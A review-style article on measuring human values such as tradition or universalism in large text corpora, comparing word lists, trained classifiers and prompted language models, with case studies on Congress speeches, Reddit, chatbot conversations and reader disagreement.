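# Measuring human values in large text corpora with language models: uses, biases and validity

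## What values are and how researchers read them in text

Measuring values in text means recording which basic goals, such as safety, tradition or equality, a document conveys, usually for thousands of documents at a time. Political scientists do this with speeches and party manifestos, and psychologists do it with essays, blogs and social media posts. For a long time, researchers either read the texts themselves or had a computer count words from a list. Many now use language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to an instruction. The researcher supplies a text and a definition of the value, and the model returns a label, which is a category or score for that text. This method is cheap and quick, but judging how far to trust the labels is harder and requires first deciding what a value is.

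### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of this work relies on a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide the life of a person or group. This definition separates values from attitudes. Wanting fewer immigrants is an attitude because it concerns one policy, while wanting a stable and orderly society is a value that may also shape the same person's opinions on policing, schools and street protests. The definition includes importance because almost everybody approves of both kindness and success, but people differ in which they give up when they cannot have both.

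Schwartz named ten values. The 2012 paper split several of them and added humility and face (protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation), bringing the total to nineteen. The table lists the original ten in roughly the order they appear around a circle, where the last value is next to the first.

| Value | Central goal | Narrower values since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
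| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Undivided |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
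| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Undivided |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The order of values around the circle depends on how compatible they are when someone tries to act on two at once. Schwartz gives simple examples in *Basic Human Values*. Seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement and benevolence lie far apart. Personal success also raises one's standing, so achievement and power are next to each other. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation lies across from tradition. The circle reduces to two contrasts. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction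 and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism shares elements of both openness and self-enhancement.

In one of Schwartz's experiments, participants in Israel divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% chose the cooperative split, compared with 35% to 43% for each other combination of the two values. People who cared about others cooperated at a high rate only if they also cared little about power, as one would expect if opposite values compete.

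Schwartz conceded from the start that the boundaries he drew between neighbouring values were arbitrary, and he and his co-authors compare the circle of values to a continuum of colours. Tradition and conformity, for example, both involve submitting to expectations, though conformity concerns those of parents, teachers or bosses, and tradition those of religion and custom. Anyone who labels texts will find such a pair hard to tell apart. The order of values around the circle can also vary. Universalism and benevolence swapped places in about half of the samples that answered one of the standard questionnaires.

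Dividing a broad value such as security into narrower ones can still reveal differences that would be lost in a single score. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, while concern for personal security did not predict it.

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, is the main alternative. It sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Because it deals with judgements of right and wrong, it has no obvious place for goals like pleasure or personal success. Much of the early computational work on moral language used it, according to *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026). In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) preferred Schwartz's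 nineteen values, partly because their dataset already used them and partly because the foundations don't make distinctions such as personal versus societal security. A researcher who studies moral outrage might reasonably choose moral foundations theory instead.

### From questionnaires to text

Psychologists normally measure values by asking people. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 or 57 items, and respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people by their goals and wishes, and respondents report how much each person resembles them, without being told that the topic is values. In both, the score for a value is the average of the ratings for its items.

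The European Social Survey, which repeats the same questions across many countries, has included a short set of portraits since its first round. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, describe the version adopted for 2025–26. It has twenty items, most of them a single short sentence. The tradition item begins "It is important to this person to follow traditions" and adds that these might be cultural, family or religious. Test interviews showed that even plain wording can be ambiguous. Refugees from Ukraine wanted to know whether to answer as they were before the war or as they were at present, and the designers added the word "now" to the instructions.

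Studying values through text avoids some limits of surveys. In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues point out that survey respondents tire, drop out and present themselves in a good light, whereas blogs and posts accumulate over years without a researcher present. Researchers can also use text to study populations that surveys do not reach, including people who have died. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite a researcher who hand-coded speeches in the Finnish parliament from 1809 to 2000 and found that appeals to certain values rose and fell with economic and social crises.

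Researchers who read values in text measure value expression, which *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) defines as the extent to which a post expresses attributes associated with a given value. This can differ from how strongly the author holds the value, and genre alone can cause the difference. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022), people wrote about formative episodes in their lives. Achievement was more prominent in these stories than in the same people's questionnaires, probably because memorable episodes often involve proving oneself.

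Missing evidence is a worse problem, because better labelling cannot fix it. Some people do not write at all, and those who post every day are a poor sample of their neighbours. People may also leave a value unstated because everyone around them shares it. In a village where every household keeps the fast, nobody needs to write that fasting matters, so few mentions of tradition could mean indifference or near-total agreement.

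### Hand coding, word lists and trained classifiers

One of the posts that Epstein and colleagues showed to annotators reads "Not all disabilities are visible!" It is a good test of whether readers can infer values from text because it names none. Everyone who rated it found a strong expression of universalism–concern, the commitment to equality, justice and protection for all people. Nobody found tradition, and the raters disagreed about humility.

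The oldest method is human coding from a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules for labeling text. A coder compares the post with each definition and infers what the writer left out, in this case that strangers misjudge people whose illness does not show and that the writer wants those people treated fairly. The codebook specifies whether such an unstated appeal counts. Coders handle irony and hints better than any word count, but Fischer and colleagues describe the method as relatively subjective, and it is too slow for most teams to code a million posts.

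Word lists are a fast way to measure values in text, but they capture less of its meaning. An early list for Schwartz's theory had three words per value, while the Personal Values Dictionary has 1,068 words in total. To build it, Ponizovskiy and colleagues gathered candidates from an earlier map of value words, Schwartz's questionnaires and the 20,000 most common words in a large web collection. At least two experts assigned each word to one value or discarded it, which left 2,570. The team then checked which words for the same value tend to appear together in fiction, personal blogs, political blogs and essays, and kept only those that passed in at least two of the four. Software counts how often each value's words occur in a text and subtracts the overall rate of value words, so the score reflects how much the text emphasizes that value relative to the others.

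The disability post gives the method only five words to work with, and it scores zero for every value unless "disabilities" or "visible" is on the list. Longer texts raise the opposite problem. "Safe" and "dangerous" both count towards security, on the assumption that people who care about security also mention danger more often. Counting both is a sensible way to detect a preoccupation with security, but it can't show whether a writer is praising the value or mocking it.

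Scores from the dictionary matched the writers' questionnaire answers weakly to moderately, with correlations of .1 to .4 for seven of the ten values (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Fischer and colleagues found average correlations of .07 and .12 in two sets of life stories. Correlations this low make the dictionary a poor guide to individuals, but it may still score the texts accurately, because even a perfect reader of those stories might have disagreed with the questionnaires.

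Trained classifiers learn from examples rather than from a fixed list. People label several thousand texts, and a program adjusts its weights until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. Yeste and Rosso trained theirs on 44,758 sentences from news articles and manifestos. For each new sentence, the program gives each of nineteen values a score between 0 and 1, and any value that scores above a threshold (they used .18) counts as present. The disability post might get .60 for universalism–concern and .02 for tradition, if the training sentences included enough remarks about unfair treatment. A classifier can therefore detect an appeal to equality that never uses the word. It may also do badly on tweets if it was trained only on newspaper prose.

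Labeling the text takes the most work. For *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), three people judged each of 4,780 new arguments against 54 detailed values, answering a yes/no question for each value. That comes to 774,360 answers, and a team that wants to define the values differently has to label the arguments again.

### Giving a language model the definition

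Researchers can use a language model to identify values without a training set. A typical prompt, printed in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), starts with a list of value names and a one-line definition of each. It then gives the task, "Identify which of the above values the SENTENCE relates to", tells the model to return only the matching names in a format that software can process, and ends with the sentence to be labelled. Given the disability post, a good model should return universalism–concern. A short script then checks the name against the permitted labels and stores it. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting when the prompt contains no solved examples and few-shot prompting when it does. The few-shot prompts in this study contained between one and twenty examples.

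So a definition now replaces thousands of labelled texts. A researcher who decides that humility should exclude religious submission can edit a line of the definition and relabel the corpus overnight. People still have to label some texts, mainly to check the model. However, researchers can't trace a model's label the way they can trace a word list's score to the words that produced it. If the model adds an explanation, that is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the label.

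Small choices in the set-up can affect the results. The study just described counts a reply in the wrong format as an empty list, so a formatting error is recorded as a finding that the sentence expresses no value. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, recorded such failures separately and dropped one of their 21 models from the main analysis because only 58% of its replies were usable.

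Their prompt also shows how much a definition can matter. It named the ten values without defining them and asked for the best three in order, with a brief reason. For a Russian text about the need to study and gain knowledge on one's own, one model returned self-direction first, then stimulation and benevolence. The first answer is right, but "benevolence" in everyday language covers kindness to anyone, while Schwartz limits it to people one is close to. A model given only the word may well use the everyday sense. The study's human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples open as they worked.

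### Scoring the labels

Researchers judge a set of labels by comparing it with reference labels, which usually come from people and may be wrong. Chetvergov and colleagues tested twenty models on 1,000 texts, 100 for each value. The counts below are rounded from their average result for the value "tradition".

| | Reference: tradition | Reference: another value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: tradition | 60 | 6 | 66 |
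| Model: another value | 40 | 894 | 934 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of the model's tradition labels that are correct, here 60 of 66, or .91. *Recall* is the share of the true tradition texts that the model found, here 60 of 100, or .60. The average model was usually right when it gave the label but gave it too rarely. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here .72, and is low if either one is low. Studies with many values often report *macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores across values, so that a rare value counts as much as a common one.

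Simple accuracy here is 954 out of 1,000, but a program that never assigned tradition to any text would still score 900. Researchers therefore prefer a measure that corrects for chance agreement. *Kappa* is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible gain over chance. Given the totals in the table, two labellers who assigned labels at random would agree on about 84.7% of texts. Kappa is therefore (.954 − .847) ÷ (1 − .847), or .70, compared with 0 for the program that never assigns tradition.

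Kappa can also measure agreement between people. In the Russian study, two annotators labelled every text and chose the same one of ten values 62.4% of the time. Chance would give about 10%, so kappa is .58. That is modest for annotators who had the same guide and had to pick exactly one value, and it is a reason not to treat either annotator's answer as the truth.

On these measures, language models do not always beat the older methods. Yeste and Rosso compared trained classifiers with prompted models on sentences from news and manifestos. About half of the sentences express no value. The best classifier reached a macro-F1 of .314 and the best prompted model .241. Both scores are low, and the comparison favours the classifiers, which had trained on sentences from the same collection. The prompted models were older open ones that received definitions but no solved examples, and Yeste and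 Rosso treat their scores as a lower bound.

*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* reports better results, though for qualities other than values. It measures the probability that a method ranks a text with a given quality above a text without it, so guessing would score 50%. Word lists scored between 66% and 72% on resilience, empathy and positive or negative tone. A trained classifier scored from 92% to nearly 100%, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model that worked from a prompt, scored from 94% to nearly 100%. Much of the gap between the two studies is probably due to the task, since deciding whether a sentence shows empathy is easier than choosing among nineteen overlapping values.

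Measured accuracy also depends on how the test texts are selected. The best model in the Russian study put the correct value first for 86% of the texts, against an average of 68%. But Chetvergov and colleagues had used two other models to choose the reference labels, kept only texts on which those two agreed, and taken the hundred highest-scoring texts for each value. At least one of two human annotators then picked the same value for 95% of the texts. The selected texts are probably clearer than those in an ordinary feed, where many posts express no particular value.

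### Random and differential error

A single score does not show where a model makes its mistakes. Suppose older and younger users each write 1,000 posts, and 100 in each group express tradition. If the model misses 40 in each group, it reports 60 for both. These counts are too low, but they still correctly show that the two groups express tradition equally often. This kind of error is called random because it does not depend on who wrote the text or what the text is about.

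Now suppose that the model detects posts about church and national holidays, which the older users write, but misses posts about a grandmother's recipes, which the younger ones prefer. It might find 90 posts from the older users and 30 from the younger ones, a threefold generation gap that does not exist. Collecting more posts would only make the false gap look more certain. This is called differential error, meaning error whose rate or direction depends on the author, group or topic.

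One simple check is to score a method separately on different parts of a corpus. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* reports such a test on texts sorted into four groups, from most typical to most unusual. On empathy, GPT-4o's scores varied across the groups by about 3% of their average, compared with 7% for the trained classifier and 32% for a simpler network built for the task. A study using the simpler network could have mistaken unusual wording for a lack of empathy.

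Models can also confuse neighbouring values mostly in one direction. In the Russian study, the models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. Similarly, they labelled 13.7% of tradition texts as conformity, but only 2.3% of conformity texts as tradition. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. Such errors do not cancel out, and they most distort the results for groups that talk most about the undercounted value. With labels like these, a party that campaigns for the rights of strangers could appear to be devoted to friends and family.

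## What language models add, and for which questions

Suppose a historian wants to know whether members of the US Congress appealed to universal rights more often in 1990 than in 1890. The record runs to many millions of words, too many to pay people to read. A word list drawn up today would miss phrases that have gone out of use, and training a classifier would take thousands of labelled speeches. A language model needs only a definition of the value being measured. A study using a model that sometimes mistakes universalism for benevolence may still be better than no study.

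*GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) makes the fullest case for the method. Asirvatham and Mokski did the work at OpenAI, while Shleifer is at Harvard. OpenAI makes the GPT models they tested, so it has a commercial interest in good results. The accuracy tests cover no other company's models, but most of the test data are public, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

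### One question for every text

Their software, GABRIEL, is a free Python library. The user supplies a spreadsheet with one text per row and describes an attribute in ordinary words, for example "How populist is the rhetoric in this speech?" GABRIEL combines each text with the question in a standard prompt, sends it to a GPT model and writes the answer in a new column as a score from 0 (the attribute is absent) to 100 (the text fully expresses it). It uses the same wording and settings for every row. Because it sends hundreds of prompts at once, it can process tens of thousands of texts in minutes.

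Barack Obama's passage about Sputnik and the race to the Moon scored 90 for optimism about technology and 4 for individualism. Harry Truman's warning about the Kremlin scored 2 for optimism about technology and 91 for a focus on foreign policy. These scores are sensible, but small differences are less meaningful. Obama's passage scored 58 for patriotism and Truman's 56, and no rule defines what earns the extra two points. Such scores are better for comparing averages over many texts than for ranking two of them. For close comparisons, GABRIEL has another function that shows the model two texts at a time, asks which expresses the attribute more, and converts the wins and losses into ratings, much like chess ratings.

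Asirvatham and colleagues admit that researchers could use GPT alone to do everything GABRIEL does. They compare it to Stata, a statistics package that people use because it is convenient and well tested. OpenAI's *Scaling social science research*, which announced the software, leaves researchers to choose what to measure, validate the results and draw conclusions.

Language models rate texts for far less money than people do. Rating all 240 State of the Union speeches on ten attributes costs $0.14 with the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, and $3.46 with the full GPT-5. Asirvatham and colleagues put the human cost at about $2,600. They assume that one person reads the two million words at normal speed, spends two more minutes on each speech and earns $15 an hour, plus a 20% fee for the hiring platform. For 100,000 sermons, the models cost between $43 and $1,083, compared with about $700,000 for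 a person.

The cost estimate for human readers is probably too low, since two minutes is little time to score ten attributes and careful studies use more than one reader. The estimate for the model leaves out the cost of having people check its scores. But that cost depends mostly on how many texts people check, and a corpus of a million texts doesn't need a much larger sample than one of ten thousand, so a team saves more on a larger corpus.

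### Accuracy on more than a thousand tasks

To test the scores, Asirvatham and colleagues started with 317,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a public repository. They kept those with human labels and open licences and used GPT to screen out unsuitable ones, which left 338. From these they drew more than 1,000 yes/no tasks with up to 200 texts each, such as deciding whether a newspaper article is about sport or whether a political speech opposes immigration. This is a much better test than the handful of favourite examples that many earlier studies used to argue for or against language models.

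GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 85% of texts in the median task, and its median F1 was .82. For the middle half of the tasks, agreement ranged from just over 70% to nearly 95%. GPT-5-mini had the same median accuracy at a fifth of the price, while the much older GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 64%. Models newer than GPT-5 probably score higher.

On roughly the worst tenth of tasks, however, even the best models were right about half the time or less, which is no better than a coin toss. The test itself may explain some of these failures, because GPT-5 inferred many of the definitions from context and the human labels contain mistakes. But a researcher measuring a new value does not know in advance whether it is one that models measure well or badly. In slides for a conference in May 2026, Asirvatham and colleagues showed that GPT's own estimate of a task's difficulty gives some warning, though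 it does not replace reading a sample. In their paper, they advise that most projects can do without comprehensive manual checks, which seems too relaxed when models do this badly on one task in ten.

They also compared GPT-5 with individual human raters. For each attribute, they measured how closely each person's ratings followed the average of the other people's, and how closely GPT-5's followed the average of everyone's. GPT-5 did better than the typical person on 13 of 23 attributes, worse on three and about the same on seven. The comparison slightly favours GPT-5, because the average used for it includes one more person and is therefore steadier and easier to match.

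A bigger problem is that 21 of the 23 attributes did not require the model to judge a text. They come from Varieties of Democracy, a project in which experts rate countries' institutions. The model received a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and rated attributes like press freedom from what it had learned in training. The other two attributes were the politeness of online messages and the formality of sentences. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the human average more closely than a typical rater's did for politeness (.52 against .45), but less closely for formality (.75 against .83).

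Since human labels can be wrong, Asirvatham and colleagues also compared GPT's ratings with outside data. GPT compiled web material about US counties and rated how willing residents were to borrow money. The ratings correlated with county credit scores published after the model was trained, though a model that only judged each county's prosperity might have produced a similar pattern. The team found little sign that GPT relied on remembered labels or guessed opinions from a speaker's general politics.

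These results are good evidence that GPT can apply a plain definition to most kinds of text. They are weaker evidence that it can identify values, because telling a sports story from other news is much easier than telling tradition from conformity. Yeste and Rosso's prompted models did poorly when choosing among nineteen values.

### Moral universalism in Congress

The study of Congress shows how much text can be covered when scoring is cheap. Asirvatham and colleagues drew 250 members at random for each year from 1880 to 2022 and joined each member's remarks from that year into a transcript of about 5,000 words. GPT scored each of the 35,750 transcripts separately. At the reading speed assumed in the cost estimate, one person would need about 12,500 hours to read them, or more than six years of full-time work.

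One of the attributes was moral universalism, defined as presenting rights and moral claims as valid for all groups rather than dependent on status or local custom. This is narrower than Schwartz's universalism, which also covers the protection of nature. Scores rose over the whole period, and Democrats generally scored higher. The parties were almost indistinguishable on this and similar social attributes from the mid-1980s until around 2008, when they separated sharply, at about the time of Obama's election and the Great Recession. Some other gaps, including those over immigration and race, opened later, while support for intervention abroad stayed bipartisan in most years.

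Many political scientists date polarization to before the Obama years. In roll-call votes, the distance between the parties began to widen sharply in the mid-1970s. Research on speech points to the 1990s, when Congress members' parties became much easier to guess from their words. Other studies treat the period around 2016 as a worsening of these older trends. Asirvatham and colleagues side with research that stresses the Obama years, and they see the sudden break they found as a challenge to accounts of gradual change.

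These studies measure different things, so their findings don't contradict each other. Two parties can vote against each other on a tax bill while both defend their position as fair to everyone. They can also use different words, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", without disagreeing about who has rights. So the parties' moral language could have split in 2008 even if their votes had split thirty years earlier.

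The averages also don't show the cause. Members may have changed how they spoke, new members who spoke differently may have replaced them, or Congress may have turned to subjects in which rights come up more often. Tracking members who served both before and after 2008 would help separate these explanations. GPT may also be better at detecting universalism in the vocabulary of recent progressive politics than in religious or older ways of saying that all people are equal, which would exaggerate the gap between the parties.

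Asirvatham and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, not a new theory of politics. Anyone who wants to rely on the date should first have people score some transcripts from both parties, from before and after 2008, with names and dates removed.

### Values on Reddit

Earlier studies on this scale used trained classifiers, and two of them covered Reddit, a site of topic forums called subreddits. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) examined whether people who argue online have different values. They collected 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 users, used a classifier to mark which of Schwartz's ten values each comment concerned, and counted the results to build a value profile for each user. They then compared the profiles of pairs of users who had agreed or disagreed about topics such as Brexit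 and climate change.

Most of their 100 tests favoured there being no link between disagreement and differences in values. The data were more than three times as likely with a link as without one in only six tests, five of which concerned Black Lives Matter. Those five tests applied different measures of similarity to the same discussions, so they are not separate findings.

People who share values may still disagree about facts and policies, but the profiles may also have been poor. The classifier recorded that a comment was about tradition but not whether the writer was for or against it, so a priest and a militant atheist could end up with the same profile.

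Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, therefore added a second classifier for the writer's stance and applied both to millions of posts and comments from 11,616 subreddits. The vegan forum scored as strongly against conformity. The forums for religion and for atheism both discussed tradition a great deal and scored as negative towards it. The forum for supporters of monarchy also scored as negative towards tradition, which is hard to believe. Its members may have been complaining about the decline of tradition, or the classifier may have been wrong. On posts that people had labelled, the classifier reached an F1 of .72, so it made many mistakes.

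Across the fifty US states, tradition came up more often in the Reddit forums of states where more people call themselves conservative in surveys (a correlation of .55) and where more people are religious (.63). Across 32 countries, however, the values on Reddit did not correlate with those from Schwartz's questionnaires (the average correlation was −.03).

Borenstein and colleagues suggest that Reddit users differ from survey respondents, or that people express themselves differently when reacting to others online. The team also had to translate foreign-language posts into English for the classifier, which may have added errors. A multilingual language model could avoid translation, but it would still be scoring Reddit users' posts.

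### Values in chatbot conversations

Conversations with chatbots are a newer kind of corpus, and AI companies hold most of them. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, examined the values that the company's model Claude expresses in its replies. According to the trade site AI News, the study began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that were not purely factual. Language models summarized the conversations and extracted 3,307 values, far more than a psychologist would put in a questionnaire.

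Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) merged these into 339 broader values. Claude then marked each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, making about 105 million judgements, compared with the 774,360 that people supplied for the Touché dataset. The sample covered three versions of Claude and twenty languages. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, the study found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian.

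Claude was both the speaker and the annotator in this study. If it labels a polite phrase as warm more readily in Arabic than in English, the results will show a difference between the languages even when the replies are equally warm. Anthropic points out that the profiles of the three versions match what users and staff already thought of them. This is some evidence that the labels work for comparing versions, but it doesn't show whether they work for comparing languages. The differences between versions were small compared with the variation between conversations. On the deference-to-caution dimension, the most cautious and most deferential versions were about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

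Anthropic (2026) has also run a pilot in which outside researchers used its conversation logs to study their own questions. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The Oxford team's early results link warmth in Claude's replies to more positive feeling among users, although it is unclear which influences the other. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Anthropic says the pilot left out business accounts, so this figure may not hold for companies.

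### Comparison with older methods

The table shows the ranking scores in *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* by method and quality. The scores are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

| Method | Resilience in tweets | Empathy in company earnings calls | Positive or negative tone in financial news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best word list tested | 71.6 | 67.1 | 71.6 |
| Simpler network trained for the task | 87.1 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
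| BERT, a pretrained model with further training for the task | 98.6 | 92.2 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 94.9 | 94.4 | Over 99.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 79.7 | 84.2 | 96.5 |

Neither BERT nor GPT-4o was consistently better than the other. This is impressive for GPT-4o because it was given only a few solved examples. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, did worse on resilience than the simpler network, but its score rose to 93.4 after further training on labelled examples. A good result for one language model is therefore weak evidence that another will do well, especially a smaller one.

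The main weakness of trained classifiers is that they can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Van der Meer and colleagues showed this with Schwartz's values. Their best classifier, trained on both arguments and short moral scenarios, reached an F1 of .79, compared with .57 for the Personal Values Dictionary. When they trained it only on thousands of labelled arguments and tested it on the scenarios, it scored .46, barely above the dictionary's .45. A prompted model does not depend on such a training set, though it too may do better on some kinds of text than others.

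*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* also tested fairness on writing about health, by comparing how often each method gave a positive label, such as high anxiety, to women and men, and to white and non-white authors. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 1 when they are equal. GPT-4o's ratios differed from 1 by an average of .05 for sex and .09 for race, compared with .09 and .15 for BERT, but BERT was slightly more accurate on all four qualities tested.

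However, equal rates are a doubtful standard for measurement. If the women in the sample did write more anxiously than the men, an accurate method would give them the label more often. To find out whether the method errs differently for women and men, a researcher needs to compare the labels with correct answers within each group.

A word list is still reasonable when readers must be able to trace every score to particular words. A classifier makes sense for a team that already has thousands of labels from the kind of text it is studying and will not change its definitions. Most studies of values have neither the labels nor a settled definition, so a language model is usually the best place to start.

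### Choosing a suitable question

Researchers must be able to define the value they want to measure. Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT score invented tweets for support for the environment. Tweets about wildlife averaged 6 out of 100 when they defined this as support for clean energy, and 85 when they gave no definition. Neither score is wrong, because they measure different things. Researchers studying "family values" would have to decide whether a call for paid parental leave counts, and whether praise for same-sex parents does. If they can't agree on such cases, the model's score will only hide their disagreement.

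The text must also contain the evidence needed. Asirvatham and colleagues suggest asking whether a person with enough time to study the document could answer the question. A reader can tell from a sermon whether it presents obedience to parents as a duty, but not whether the congregation agrees. Similarly, Reddit posts can show how often Danes and Poles appeal to tradition on the site, but the Reddit comparison of countries gives little reason to think the posts show which nation is more traditional.

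People must be able to check a sample in a reasonable amount of time. One person can label 500 tweets in about a day, while 500 of the Congress transcripts would take around 190 hours. Shorter extracts would take less time, if the value shows up in them. Privacy rules can make checking impossible. The outside teams that used Anthropic's logs could see only totals, so they tested their questions on a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations.

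Finally, the expected difference should be large compared with the likely error. Suppose a model finds 80% of the speeches that express a value and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If the true shares are 30% in one party and 20% in the other, the measured shares will be 31% and 24%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to seven. If the true share is instead 20% in both parties, but the model wrongly flags 12% of the remaining speeches in one party and 10% in the other, the results will show a gap of 1.6 points where none exists.

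Detecting a two-point difference therefore requires much more accurate labels than detecting a twenty-point one. When Asirvatham and colleagues scored Reddit discussions for toxicity, the averages ranged from below 1 in a forum for trading Pokémon to 82 in a forum about politics. Labelling errors could hardly explain a gap that large, but they could more easily explain a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two versions of Claude.

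## Deciding whose reading of a value counts

Counting a model's errors assumes that each text has a correct label, but when the labels are values, it is often unclear who should assign them. Epstein and colleagues' study of X, formerly Twitter, used the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" because readers disagreed about how much it expressed hedonism and stimulation. Another reader might see tradition in it, or a wish to show off the plates.

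### Four possible targets

Suppose someone who cares most about achievement, and would put it first on a questionnaire, writes a post while looking forward to a good dinner. The writer means to convey pleasure. Some followers take the post as a remark about family custom and others as a boast. A trained coder, whose codebook requires an explicit statement of a goal, records no value. None of these people is mistaken, because each is answering a different question.

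| Target | Answer for the plates post | Human evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Value the author holds | Achievement | A questionnaire from the author, ideally with reports from people who know the author well |
| Value the author means to convey | Hedonism | The author's own account of the post, collected soon after writing |
| Value readers perceive | Tradition for some, power for others | Ratings from a sample of the readers the study is about |
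| Value an expert would code | None | At least two trained coders, a codebook and a rule for settling disagreements |

Researchers often collect evidence about one thing and draw conclusions about another. Van der Meer and colleagues, for example, built value profiles of Reddit users with a classifier trained on other people's labels, so they treated what annotators saw in a text as evidence of what its author cared about. *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics* (2024) separates the two and studies the values people perceive in lyrics. Its authors knew of no earlier attempt to measure perceived values in text.

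The corpus may also make some readings impossible to collect. A historian studying the speeches of a member of Congress who died in 1910 cannot survey the speaker or the audience, and has to rely on experts who know the language of the period. A company that wants to know how its feed comes across to users needs ratings from those users rather than an expert's coding.

### How far readers agree

Epstein and colleagues chose readers' perceptions as their target. In May 2024 they recruited 281 X users in the United States, roughly matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. A browser extension copied 265,442 posts from these users' feeds. 1,079 people then rated 5,211 of these posts for all nineteen of Schwartz's values, from 0 (not expressed) to 6 (strongly expressed). Each person rated 30 posts, and six people rated a typical post.

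The raters practised on four invented posts and then had to get at least two of four test posts right. To save time, they first looked for broad groups of values and considered narrower values only within the groups they thought were present, so a rater who saw no concern for others in a post never considered humility or tolerance separately.

Even so, agreement was low. The team ranked each person's nineteen scores for a post and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

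| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation | Difference from person-to-person agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted without examples | .165 | −18% |
| Another person | .201 | |
| The average of the other raters | .260 | +29% |
| GPT-4o after further training on ratings | .294 | +46% |
| The personalized model | .334 | +66% |

These figures are low partly because of how agreement is measured. If one reader finds only a little caring in a post and another finds only a little dependability, they agree that seventeen values are absent, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. If both find no values, the correlation cannot be calculated, so the team had to leave out these cases of perfect agreement. The figures are useful for comparing the rows of the table, but they don't show that readers of X have almost nothing in common.

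Readers of the post about invisible disabilities agreed about equality and tradition but disagreed about humility. Some thought the post strongly expressed humility because it warns against judging strangers too quickly. Schwartz defines humility as recognizing one's own insignificance and being satisfied with what one has, so an expert coder might reject that reading, but a study of what readers perceive has to include it.

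Raters also disagreed because they noticed different things first. One post described an American football player who publicly thanked a teacher from fourth grade. One rater wrote that it is important to thank those who inspire us, which suggests the values of caring or dependability. Another thought the story was about the player's success.

### How a model helped to choose the posts

GPT-4o had a large part in selecting these posts. It first removed the 37% of 142,652 otherwise eligible posts that it judged hard to understand. After a further check for unsuitable content, it scored the rest for all nineteen values. For each user and value, the team then drew a post from that user's feed that GPT-4o had scored at least 4 out of 6 for that value. This is a sensible way to find rare values, since a random sample of the same size might contain very few posts about personal safety.

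However, the sample can't show how common each value is on X. It also hides some of GPT-4o's mistakes, because a post in which people would see tradition but GPT-4o detected no value at all had almost no chance of reaching the raters. The screening worked better for some values than others. Posts that GPT-4o picked out for nature averaged 3.08 in the human ratings for that value, against .47 for the rest. For humility the averages were 1.43 and 1.35, so GPT-4o's scores were almost no help in finding posts that people rated higher for it.

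Agreement in an ordinary feed could be higher or lower than in this sample. Many ordinary posts express no value, and readers would probably agree about those. They would probably disagree more about in-jokes and fragments of arguments, which GPT-4o tended to discard as hard to follow. Adding a few hundred unscreened posts, drawn at random, would help to test both predictions.

### Fitting a model to each reader

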